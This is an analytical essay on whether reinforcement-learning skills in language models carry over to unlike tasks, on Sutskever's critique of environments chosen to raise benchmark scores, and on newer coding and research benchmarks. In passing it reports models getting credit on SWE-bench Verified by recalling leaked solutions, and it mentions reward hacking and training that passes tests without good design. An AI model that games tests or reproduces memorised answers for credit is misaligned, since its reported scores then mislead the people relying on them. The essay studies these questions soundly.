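In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of Amodei's claim that skills carry over to tasks without checkable results. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter base model on 5,000 prompts each. Some copies were trained on problems with definite answers, and another on open-ended chat, using rewards from a reward model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

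The researchers measured chat quality with AlpacaEval 2, in which another AI model judges how often a model's responses beat reference responses. The other two columns show results on ordinary tests of mathematics and programming.

| Practice | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Chat (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
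| Many subjects, checked answers | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics made the model much better at chat, which gives Amodei's claim some support, but the gain was less than half of that from training on chat itself. Adding more subjects helped only a little. Another model, General-Reasoner-4B, was trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects and scored only 30.3. For this kind of task, training on a wider range of problems with definite answers was a poor substitute for a reward that reflects what people want.

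An AI model assigns the chat score, and it may score answers much as the reward model does. Yin and colleagues found a similar gap on a second benchmark after adjusting for length and formatting, so style alone does not explain it. None of these studies tested tasks like writing a novel or managing a project for a year, which are much further from ordinary training than answering a chat message well.

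### Why gains often run one way

Training on chat improved mathematics performance almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved chat much less. Transfer was similarly asymmetric in the other studies. In Xi and colleagues' larger model, training on SearchQA raised the WebShop score by 18.5 points, while training on WebShop raised the SearchQA score by only 2.1. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, mathematics was the most useful domain to train on and the hardest to improve by training on other domains.

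Training on SearchQA raised WebShop scores about nine times as much as training on WebShop raised SearchQA scores, partly because SearchQA had less room for improvement. Even direct practice raised the SearchQA score by only 14.9 points, compared with 57.9 for WebShop. As a share of the gain from direct practice, training on SearchQA brought 32% on WebShop and the reverse brought 14%, which narrows the difference to about twofold. Xi and colleagues suggest that SearchQA teaches a model to write flexible queries and pick out the relevant parts of long results. WebShop requires both skills, but practice on it may give a model little experience of refining a failed search.

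Some domains may also involve skills that others use. Hu and colleagues suggest that knowledge-intensive reasoning includes much of what mathematics requires, but not the reverse. The model copy they trained on knowledge questions did make a small but significant gain in mathematics. Yin and colleagues' chat prompts covered many subjects, and they suspect that the reward model's scores partly reflect correct reasoning. If so, training on chat may also have trained the model to reason.

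Shared answer formats could produce the same pattern. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, the graders for mathematics and general knowledge both checked for a final answer inside a box, whereas SQL answers needed a different marker. The largest gain in the study was on general knowledge after training on mathematics. Part of that gain could come from learning to box the answer or to finish within the 4,096-token limit.

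The usual measures of similarity cannot explain a difference in direction. The Jeffreys divergence between mathematics and programming is the same whichever comes first. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferability for General Reasoning*, use a measure closer to the training itself. If *g*_A and *g*_B are the gradients for two domains, meaning the directions in which a small change to the parameters alters each domain's training loss fastest, then a step of size η for domain A changes the loss in domain B roughly as follows:

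*L*_B(θ − η*g*_A) ≈ *L*_B(θ) − η(*g*_A · *g*_B).

If the dot product of the two domains' gradients, *g*_A · *g*_B, is positive, training on A should also help B. The product is the same in either order, so to a first approximation each domain should help the other equally. The asymmetry has to come from what the approximation leaves out, such as differences in step size, changes in the gradients during training, and how a lower loss translates into test scores.

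The measure is still useful for choosing what to train on. Yang and colleagues built a procedure that favours domains where the model is currently learning and whose gradients agree with those of other domains. It improved average accuracy by up to 2.8 points over a version based only on how much the model was learning.

### Whether the findings conflict

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how similar the training and test tasks are. Stojanovski and colleagues' puzzles and Hu and colleagues' legal questions both count as "other domains", but an algebra problem written by a program is far more like a game than like a contract. *Golden Goose* (2026), a paper on producing training tasks from ordinary web text, notes that the reasoning in hand-built puzzle environments often resembles the reasoning in existing problems with checkable answers. Hu and colleagues also found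 transfer between mathematics and programming. Their negative result concerns transfer to medicine, law and finance, which are less similar to the training tasks.

How far training gains carry depends on more than how different the tasks are. Zhu and colleagues found that training in mathematics produced a very large gain in general knowledge, while Hu and colleagues found none, although both tests included medical and legal questions. The starting models may explain the difference. Hu and colleagues started with a model that DeepSeek had already taught to imitate R1's reasoning, so it had less to gain from learning to reason step by step, and further training could mostly add skills specific to mathematics. Zhu and colleagues' model scored only 25% in mathematics under their grading, which left plenty of room for general improvement.

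On this account, early reinforcement learning teaches habits that help almost everywhere, and later training teaches skills that help mainly with tasks like those practiced. Hu and colleagues found a small piece of evidence for this when they repeated the mathematics training with a Llama model that had not learned from R1. The model gained 6.5 points in mathematics and 1.4 elsewhere, and the second gain was statistically significant. SCALER's results also fit this account, since most of its larger model's gain came from the first 8 environments. DeepCoder-1.5B is one exception. It started from the same R1-taught model, trained on programming, and gained 4.0 points in other domains.

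Studies also disagree about which domains are worth training on. Zhu and colleagues found that mathematics transferred best to other domains. Yang and colleagues, who tested six domains with models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, found that it was among the worst. In their experiment, training on tables improved accuracy on simulation problems by 14.6 points, compared with 5.0 points for the same amount of training on mathematics. The value of a domain seems to depend on what the model already knows and which tasks it will be given next. Developers therefore cannot assume that more training on mathematics, or any other single subject, will produce general skill.

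If models learn general habits early and from almost any environment, the experiments on transfer are weaker evidence for building thousands of environments than they first appear. They show that some training helps with unlike tasks, but not that the thousandth environment adds much beyond covering the tasks it resembles.

### From small models to the largest

Nearly all of these experiments used small models, as did those on the number of environments. Zhu and colleagues point out that companies often deploy models that are orders of magnitude larger, and call for studies of those.

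Model size could plausibly increase or reduce how far training gains carry to unlike tasks. A large model has learned more in pretraining, so a habit such as checking its work could help it on more tasks. But it may already have such habits before a given round of training, in which case the new gains would be mostly specific to the tasks practised.

Comparisons between model sizes have not settled whether larger models transfer better. Hu and colleagues conclude that they do not, but they compared four model families, and in some of these the larger model also had a different starting model or training set. In one family, the change outside the training domain was +2.6 points at 3 billion parameters, −23.3 at 7 billion and +24.3 at 14 billion, which can hardly be an effect of size. Xi and colleagues found almost equal transfer at 3 and 7 billion parameters, but that range is too small to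 extend the finding to a leading model.

Results from Stojanovski and colleagues hint that large models carry over more of their skills to unlike tasks. On the hard settings of their puzzles, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 63.5% and R1 scored 59.5%, while the best models without reasoning training scored about 41%. Probably few of these puzzles were used directly in training, so skills from mathematics and programming seem to have carried over. But the models differed in much more than their reinforcement learning, and R1's training did include logic puzzles. Transfer can also fail in a very large model, as when R1-Zero succeeded in programming contests but did poorly on practical coding.

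The small-model results are therefore a better guide to how transfer works than to how much of it a leading lab should expect. In a model of any size, a habit learned in one environment can do harm in another, and a test that shares its answer format with the training will exaggerate transfer. But the average gain of 3.4 points in new environments could be much higher or lower for a model a hundred times larger. A lab could find out by repeating Xi and colleagues' comparison with a leading model and environments it already owns.

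## Environments chosen to raise evaluation scores

No leading lab seems to have published such a comparison, so arguments about the environments these labs use rest on indirect evidence. The best-known criticism comes from Ilya Sutskever, in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel titled *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. Sutskever wanted to explain why models did so well on hard evaluations (sets of test tasks, also called benchmarks) while their economic impact lagged far behind. He described a programmer who asks a model to fix a bug. The model introduces a second bug, and when the programmer points this out, it fixes the second and brings back the first.

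### Sutskever's argument

Sutskever's explanation has four steps:

1. Pretraining used all the text available, so nobody had to decide which skills to include.
2. People have to make RL environments, so they do have to decide.
3. They take inspiration from evaluations, because they want a new model's scores to look good at release.
4. Models generalize poorly, so what they learn in these environments does not carry far.

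He concluded that scores would rise faster than usefulness. He was cautious, saying this could explain a lot of what people were seeing and that the copying from evaluations was probably inadvertent. He also offered a more whimsical explanation, that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded to do basic things.

The third and fourth steps depend on each other, which a simple model makes clear. Suppose a model succeeds at a rate *p* on tasks that resemble its training and at a lower rate *q* on other tasks. If a share *a* of the evaluation's tasks resemble the training, and a share *b* of real work does, then

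evaluation score − success at real work = (*a* − *b*) × (*p* − *q*).

With *a* = 90%, *b* = 40%, *p* = 80% and *q* = 30%, the model scores 80% on the evaluation and succeeds at 55% of real work. Either condition alone would close this 25-point gap: the environments represent real work as well as they represent the evaluation, or the model's skills transfer perfectly.

In the interview, Patel suggested that a developer could either add environments for more kinds of work, which raises *b*, or find a way of learning that generalizes better, which raises *q*. Sutskever considered poor generalization the more fundamental problem. But his argument applies only to a collection that keeps growing with tasks like those in the evaluations, so that *a* rises and *b* hardly changes.

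Patel, not Sutskever, remarked that the real reward hacking is done by human researchers who focus too much on evaluations. The comparison is good because a model may complete every training task as intended, yet its high score can still overstate its capability if researchers chose those tasks to raise the score.

Sutskever's analogy compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves all the problems, memorizes the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does really well. Patel and Sutskever agreed that the second student would have the better career. Sutskever thought models were like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every contest problem they can find and then generate variations. R1-Zero looks a lot like the first student, since it has a high contest ranking but is poor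 at practical coding.

The analogy shows that a score means less when more practice went into it, but not that the practice did any harm. The student who practiced for 100 hours was already talented (Sutskever called this the "it" factor), and another 9,900 hours would not have removed the talent. Similarly, a model trained heavily for a benchmark may be just as good at other work as it would have been without that training. The main loss is whatever else the developer could have taught it with the same computing power.

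### How closely environments resemble benchmarks

The step about pretraining is roughly right, although developers do filter their text, as OpenAI did for GPT-2. The experiments on transfer support the step about poor generalization, at least for small models. The claim about how people choose environments is the weakest step.

Barber and Denain's interviews provide some evidence that environments are chosen to raise evaluation scores. They compare bug-fixing environments to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. Both the environments and the benchmark use the project's own tests as the grader. One founder made the same comparison for simpler coding environments. Prime Intellect, the company behind INTELLECT-3, has offered bounties for environments based on prominent benchmarks. Vendors sell environments for both training and benchmarking, although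 an employee of one start-up said it received 10 to 20 times as many requests for training. One researcher thought the best people to build training tasks were probably those who had created widely used benchmarks.

This is good evidence that the environments resemble the benchmarks, but weak evidence that labs chose them to raise scores. Benchmark designers and environment builders both need tasks that a program can grade, and old bug fixes that come with tests are an easy source. They might have ended up with similar tasks even if nobody at a lab cared about scores. The bounties are more direct evidence of motive, but they come from one company and also cover textbook questions and AI research tasks. The founder who mentioned SWE-bench was describing a move away from it, towards environments where the model uses a code-hosting site, a project tracker and an editor as a working engineer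 would. Sutskever was relying partly on what he had heard. Leading labs do not publish lists of their environments, so outsiders cannot check how many resemble a public test.

### Leaked answers and training aimed at a test

Choosing environments to raise a benchmark score is different from contamination, in which a model has been trained on the benchmark's answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a check for contamination in which GPT-5 questioned three other models over 15 turns about each problem in the benchmark to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

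Those leaks may have nothing to do with RL environments. The problems come from public repositories that many developers use as training text, so contamination is partly a side effect of training on everything available, which also spared developers from having to choose.

The two problems also require different tests, because each raises scores on a different range of tasks.

| Reason for a high score | New problems of the same type | Other work that needs the same ability |
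|---|---|---|
| Leaked answers | Score falls | Score falls |
| Training aimed at the test | Score holds | Score falls |
| General skill | Score holds | Score holds |

A benchmark designer who writes new problems in the old format can therefore expose leaked answers but not aimed training. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, measured how little such problems reveal. They took a benchmark that was already split into training problems and test problems. They applied reinforcement learning to one copy of a model on the training problems and to another copy on the test problems themselves, then gave both copies the test. Their measure, the oracle performance gap, is

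gap = (*S*_test − *S*_train) ÷ *S*_test,

where *S*_test is the score of the copy that trained on the test problems and *S*_train is the score of the other copy.

On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before this training, and both copies scored 74.0% after it. Across four benchmarks and two model sizes, the gap between the copies was never more than about 1% in either direction. For models that learned by imitating written answers, the gap ranged from 5% to 36%.

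Chen and colleagues conclude that keeping test problems out of the training set is no longer enough to measure generalization after reinforcement learning. A more favourable interpretation is that a right-or-wrong reward carries too little information for the model to memorize answers, so it learns methods that work equally well on training and test problems. Either way, a developer with enough problems like those in a benchmark can get the same score as one who trains on the benchmark itself. The developer may not need many, since a model trained on a tenth of MATH's training problems reached 73.6%.

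### Stress tests for skill and shortcut

To test what the models had learned, Chen and colleagues changed the problems in ways that should matter little to a model with general skill. In one experiment, they pooled 44,785 problems from the four benchmarks and measured their similarity with a program that represents the meaning of text as numbers. They trained a model on 2,000 problems from the middle of one cluster, then tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from that cluster. The table shows the change in score in percentage points.

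| Distance from the training problems | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Closest | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest | −3.75 | −2.50 |

A loss of 2.5 points on 80 problems is only two problems, so the reversal at the farthest distance could be due to chance. The steady decline in both models is more convincing. It also suggests that a benchmark made up mostly of close problems would show a sizable gain from training that was useless or slightly harmful elsewhere.

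In another experiment, researchers sorted mathematics problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on the harder levels did well on easy problems, while those trained on the easier levels struggled with hard ones. The averages over all five levels were nearly identical, so a single overall score would not have shown the difference. Xi and colleagues found much better transfer from easy tasks to hard ones, but much of the difficulty in their environments may have been learning the commands.

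The most striking drop in accuracy came from changing the rules of mathematics. Some altered problems stated a new order of operations, with addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so that 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied the new rule. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.8% on ordinary problems and 41.2% on altered ones. In the example that Chen and colleagues examined, it applied the usual rule instead of the new one. Three doctoral students checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% of them solvable, so faulty problems explain little of the drop.

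This is a real weakness, but reinforcement learning may not have caused it. The comparison covers only models that had already had that training, and a model that has read the usual order of operations many thousands of times in pretraining might ignore a new one even without reinforcement learning. The experiments also used small models and mostly mathematics. Chen and colleagues say they do not know whether the same pattern holds for writing code, the subject of most of the dispute about benchmarks.

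### When the evaluation measures valuable work

Developers can reasonably answer part of the criticism by pointing out that training for an evaluation is training for the job if the evaluation consists of work that customers want. A firm that needs its expense reports filed is no worse off if a model learned to file them because an evaluation included them. In the simple model, the evaluation and the firm's work then resemble the training equally, so *a* equals *b* and the gap is zero.

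Some evaluations are harder than others to score well on without doing the work well. OpenAI gives the example of GDPval, for which experts in different fields write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole. This process costs much more than running a program's tests.

The reply depends on the evaluation measuring what makes the work valuable, and evaluations that are easy to grade often do not. One researcher pointed out to Barber and Denain that many programs may pass a set of tests, some better designed than others. Training a model only to pass the tests does not reward the better design, even though whoever maintains the program will prefer it.

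Targeting also makes a score less useful to a buyer who wants to predict how a model will do on other tasks. Once a lab has trained a model for expense reports, a high score on them still accurately measures that skill, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can prepare a budget. Keeping the test tasks private only partly prevents this, since a lab can hire similar experts to write similar tasks.

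### Coding tests in 2026

If Sutskever is right, leading models should do much worse on unfamiliar tests than on well-known ones, and be less useful in practice than either set of scores suggests. SWE-bench Verified appears to support this prediction. OpenAI, which created this version of the benchmark in 2024, said in February 2026 that gains on it no longer reflected meaningful gains in real-world software development, and stopped reporting scores.

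OpenAI's reasons were different from Sutskever's. Besides the leaked answers, OpenAI found that many of the tests were wrong. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests required a particular function name that the problem never mentioned, and others checked for features that it did not specify.

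That is about 82 flawed problems out of 500. If all of them were impossible and the rest were sound, a model that had not seen the solutions could score at most about 84%, and the leading models were already close to that. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case its reasoning showed that it recalled the project's release notes. So the benchmark understated what models could do while also giving them credit for material they had seen in training. This supports the general warning that scores can become a poor measure of usefulness, but it is weak evidence about how RL environments are chosen.

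FrontierCode is a better test of the criticism. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June for Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. The benchmark measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the model's change, which requires good design as well as working code. The maintainers write the tasks and the grading criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails an essential criterion scores zero.

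Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, uses more projects and larger tasks. All the models did worse on it than on version 1.1, but by very different amounts.

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 20% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 40% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 45% |
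| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 48% |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 56% |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 60% |

The table doesn't clearly show that some developers had trained for tasks like those in the older version, because version 2.0 is also harder. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average, and it has 43% more essential criteria. A harder test can separate strong models from weaker ones even if no developer trained for the older version's tasks. Such training should also have changed the ranking, because some models would lose an advantage that others never had, but only SWE-2 moved by more than one place, from third to sixth.

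Cognition's description of the failures fits the criticism better than the scores do. Cognition considers models very good at following the long, careful specifications that most coding benchmarks contain. Its example, a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0, lists which features to build, which to leave out and how fast the program must run. FrontierCode's prompts leave more requirements unstated. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough engineer fixes both. Models often miss such requirements, and replication training, with its detailed specifications, would give them little practice at noticing them.

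A newer benchmark, FrontierCS 2, counts against the criticism. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* that researchers at Berkeley took the published code of 48 computer-science papers and deleted the part that contained each paper's main contribution. An agent then had five hours, without internet access, to write a replacement that performed better than the original. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of the 48 tasks. The models may have read some of the papers in pretraining, but remembering the original code would not be enough to beat it. The benchmark came out in December 2026, after these models, so their developers could not have trained for it specifically, though they could have trained on other tasks that involve making code run better.

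The models also rank differently on FrontierCS 2 than on FrontierCode. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher than Gemini 4 Argon on FrontierCode 2.0, but on FrontierCS 2 Argon passed 26 tasks and Astra passed 22. A difference of four tasks out of 48 could easily be chance, but it is a reason not to treat coding as one skill on which a single benchmark can rank models.

### Simple questions

Sutskever was puzzled that models could do amazing things and still make basic mistakes. The benchmark Humanity's First Exam measures how often this still happens. The best five models answer 96% to 98% of its 544 questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and counted how often a model was consistently right across both the variants and repeated attempts. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent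 at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

Part of the fall is arithmetic, since a model with a 97% chance of getting each answer right has only a 0.97⁴ = 89% chance of getting four independent answers right. But a business needs consistency if nobody will check the results, so the lower figure may be closer to what users experience. For some weaker models, the share of a group's questions solved at least once was as much as 80 points higher than the share solved consistently.

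These failures loosely fit the criticism. Developers rarely advertise how well a model counts mugs, so they have little reason to build environments for that skill. But most of the wrong answers involve visual perception, where extra reasoning time also helped much less than it did on text. The cause may be how models process images, which different environments might not fix.

Kelly and colleagues' choice of questions also makes models look more uneven than they are. In May and June 2026, they picked questions that some model had failed and that seemed absurd to fail. By November, the best models answered nearly all of them correctly. The models may have improved in general, or their developers may have trained them on similar questions, but the mistakes were evidently not permanent in this kind of model.

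Other visual mistakes are more persistent. In *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026), Elorian, an AI company that tests visual understanding, showed models a photograph of a library shelf and asked whether two more white books would fit. They would fit in the existing gaps, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 each answered no on all three attempts. This is one of a few examples the company chose to display, so it shows that such failures exist but not how common they are.

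### Research tasks

Evaluations are supposed to predict how useful a model will be at work, and AI companies now have some figures from their own work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the estimated rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

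These figures count against the idea that scores are rising but usefulness is not, because they describe work that OpenAI's researchers wanted done. However, they are estimates, and the researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so some of the rise could come from better delegation. OpenAI may also have built environments from its own research work. That would be a harmless kind of targeting, but the figures would then not show how well the same models do in other people's jobs.

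Success also varied greatly with the type of task. OpenAI put it at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Capability is uneven here, but not in the pattern that would follow from Sutskever's argument. Coding has more environments and more famous benchmarks than almost any other field, yet the low figure is for writing code. Writing this code is probably just harder. A monitor has to notice when something goes wrong, whereas a change to the code has to be correct, fast and compatible with a large existing system.

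METR's work on Anthropic suggests that the usefulness is substantial, at least within AI research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) summarizes METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which Lifland and colleagues convert to a speed-up of 1.7 times. The estimate is hard for outsiders to assess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Faster progress at an AI lab is also different from the broad economic impact that Sutskever found missing.

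METR also tested public models on new tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updates a chart of the longest tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. On the original tasks, that length doubled every four months. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If earlier gains had come mainly from training for METR's older tasks, the new tasks should have revealed this, but they did not.

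Models did less well on tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR had models design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit Sutskever's comparison of models to a contestant who excels at set problems but has poor taste.

### Targeting and ease of grading

Labs may instead train on whatever a program can grade, without considering evaluations. This would also explain why models do better on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgement. The resulting models would be strong on most benchmarks, because those also consist of tasks that a program can grade, but weak at designing a useful evaluation.

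The two explanations predict different results on checkable work that no well-known benchmark covers. Models should do badly on it if labs mainly copy evaluations and skills transfer poorly, but well if labs train on whatever they can grade. The models did well on the closest examples, METR's new tasks and FrontierCS 2. This is only modest evidence that ease of grading is the main cause, because the new tasks may resemble older benchmarks closely enough for training aimed at those benchmarks to help.

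None of these results isolates the effect of environments. A model that does better on FrontierCode 2.0 may have had better environments, but it may also be larger, have learned more in pretraining or have spent longer reasoning about each task. A poor score on a new test could mean that the developer trained for the old test or that the new one is harder, and outsiders who do not know what the developer trained on cannot tell which.

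A lab could test whether targeting benchmarks makes a model less useful by giving two copies of one model the same amount of reinforcement learning, with graders of similar quality. The first copy would train in environments chosen to resemble public benchmarks, and the second in environments drawn from a random sample of customer requests. The lab would then test both copies on the benchmarks and on private customer work that neither had trained on. If the first copy scored higher on the benchmarks but lower on the private work, Sutskever would be right that targeting makes a model less useful. If it scored higher on the benchmarks and the same on the private work, targeting would have inflated the scores without that effect.

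## Rehearsing skills in advance versus learning on the job

Developers would worry much less about which environments to build if a model could learn a new job the way a capable employee does. A new employee who has never seen the company's expense software usually learns it in a few days, without first practicing on a simulation. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Amodei and Sutskever, thinks the labs' spending on environments shows how far models are from learning this way.

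### Patel's dilemma

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) notes that AI labs pay a supply chain of companies to teach models skills such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn such skills on the job, and that human-level AI is not near if they won't.

One of Patel's examples comes from a dinner with a biologist whose work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage (a kind of immune cell) or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel thought this missed the point, because another lab prepares its slides differently and the biologist will have some other small task tomorrow. Employers value people partly because nobody has to set up a training process for each of these tasks.

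Patel took part of the argument from the AI researcher Beren Millidge, whose *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes much of the recent improvement in models to better data. Labs pay doctors, people with PhDs and other experts billions of dollars to write questions and worked answers, and they buy website replicas. Millidge compared this to expert systems, programs in which developers wrote experts' rules by hand. If models need this much help, he argued, they probably lack the core learning ability that human-level AI would require.

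Millidge said this had moved him only slightly towards expecting human-level AI later, and he presented little detailed evidence. His comparison with expert systems also fits imitation better than reinforcement learning. An expert system could apply only the rules people had written into it, whereas R1-Zero learned hard mathematics without worked examples from people.

Patel has a financial interest in the subject. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) lists him among the investors who put $9.1 million into Mechanize. His essay does little to promote the company, since it describes such training as either pointless or a sign that human-level AI is far away.

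### Gaps in the dilemma

Training in advance can be worthwhile even for a model that learns quickly. If learning a workplace chat application costs $5 of computing power each time a model starts work for a new customer, a $300,000 copy of the application would pay for itself after 60,000 customers, not counting the cost of training in it. A copy of a task that exists in only one laboratory would never recover its cost. Patel concedes the point for common tools such as browsers, but thinks people underrate how much of most jobs is specific to one company.

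He also treats the labs' purchases as evidence of what they believe. Automating an AI researcher doesn't require teaching a model to make PowerPoint slides, so he argues that labs that teach this skill must expect models to remain poor at learning on the job. This is weak evidence, because a lab that expects much better models in three years still has products to sell until then.

The dilemma also assumes that models either will soon be able to learn on the job or won't. Patel himself expects this ability to develop gradually, with real progress in 2026 and human-level ability after another 5 to 10 years. A model that learns moderately well could benefit from both kinds of training.

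A reader commenting on the essay raised a more important possibility, that a model might learn how to learn by practicing in enough varied environments. This is a version of the strong claim in which the general skill is learning itself. The agent could work out an unfamiliar situation as it went, keeping notes for itself. In that case, the labs could be right to buy thousands of environments even if human-level AI is near.

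### Learning to learn

A model has learned to learn if practice on some tasks makes it improve faster on new ones. A model that has only stored many separate skills can do the tasks it practised well on the first attempt, but may not improve any faster at others. A model can learn a new task without changing its parameters by using the record of its earlier attempts in its context (the text it is processing).

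Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, measure this with regret, the amount by which a model falls short of the best possible performance over *T* attempts:

regret = *T* × (best expected score per attempt) − (expected total score over *T* attempts).

On an unfamiliar task that an expert would complete every time, a model with a fixed success rate of 30% has a regret of 3 − 0.9 = 2.1 after three attempts. A model whose success rate rises from 20% to 50% to 80% has a regret of 1.5, even though it starts lower. If both success rates then stay constant, each additional attempt adds 0.7 to the first model's regret and only 0.2 to the second's.

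Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a model little reason to learn this way, since it rewards each attempt separately. An attempt that fails but reveals how the environment works earns nothing. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, instead train on several attempts in sequence and give an early attempt partial credit for later success. The technical name is meta-reinforcement learning. With two attempts, the quantity to maximise is

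first reward + γ × second reward,

where γ is a discount, normally 0.6 in their experiments. Suppose a model can guess, with a 30% chance of success each time, or explore, which succeeds only 10% of the time at first but raises the chance to 80% on the second attempt. Judged on one attempt, guessing wins by 0.30 to 0.10. If the model stops once it succeeds, guessing is worth 0.30 + 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.43 over two attempts, and exploring is worth 0.10 + 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.53. Training on the pair therefore favours exploration.

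An environment for this kind of training needs rules that the model does not know and cannot memorise. *Connect the Dots* (2026) describes a simple example, a grid game where the buttons A, B, C and D move the player up, down, left and right, but which button does which changes with every new environment. The model has to press the buttons to find out what each one does, and it does better on later tasks if it remembers.

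A booking site could work the same way. Each copy might have its own unstated rules about deposits, cancellations and which discounts combine. The site would show the consequences of each action during the attempt, so the model could adjust before the final score. If a wrong booking used up part of a fixed budget and the model could not cancel it, trying every button would be a bad strategy, and the model would have to learn when to test an idea and when to read the terms first. This resembles the changing rules that Zhang and colleagues want, but the grader would also reward improvement over time.

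### The engineer at TSMC

Greenblatt defended a version of this idea in August 2026, in a podcast debate with Patel titled *Ryan Greenblatt – Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*. Patel asked how an AI could become good at running a chip factory or getting a bill through Congress without data from those jobs. He thought models had become good at coding largely because experts had put their judgement into coding environments, and no such environments exist for running a factory.

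Greenblatt answered with the example of an AI starting work as an engineer at TSMC, the Taiwanese chip maker. Its developers would have trained it in a huge number of environments where it had to adapt quickly, learn from feedback and manage limited resources, and where a mistake could leave it much worse off. It would arrive without much stored knowledge of TSMC's engineering and learn on the job, through a scaled-up version of learning from context.

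Patel replied that very smart people are often ineffective in fields they do not know, and that a brilliant new graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do. Greenblatt asked how long the graduate would have to prepare. He thought a quick learner with time to practise and talk to experts would do fairly well, because most fields are "fundamentally pretty shallow".

His best evidence was how models learn a large code base. He estimated that a leading model can understand one in an hour about as well as a person could in a few weeks, whereas models from about two years earlier reached perhaps a day's worth of understanding. But the model's understanding then levels off well below that of someone who has worked on the code for two years. This supports both men, because models have become much better at the initial learning, but an engineer's value to TSMC probably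 depends heavily on the understanding that comes after the first few weeks.

Greenblatt also argued that distant transfer already happens. He bet that a random sample of the environments used to train Anthropic's Mythos would look very different from the work people give it, and that transfer, along with a small amount of realistic data, makes up for the difference. If he is right, a developer does not need an environment for every job. But he was guessing about environments that Anthropic has not published, and much of the improvement on real work could come from the small amount of realistic data.

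When Patel pressed Greenblatt on tasks without a clear grader, Greenblatt said it was hard to name one on which models had not improved a lot between GPT-4 and Mythos. He gave essay writing as an example of this improvement, but accepted that Mythos could still be worse than a typical professional at parts of a job. The improvement is real, but its source is unclear because labs also improved pretraining and trained directly on people's preferences over those years. In Yin and colleagues' experiment, training on preferences helped chat much more than practice on checkable problems did.

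### Politics, business and other tasks that nobody can simulate

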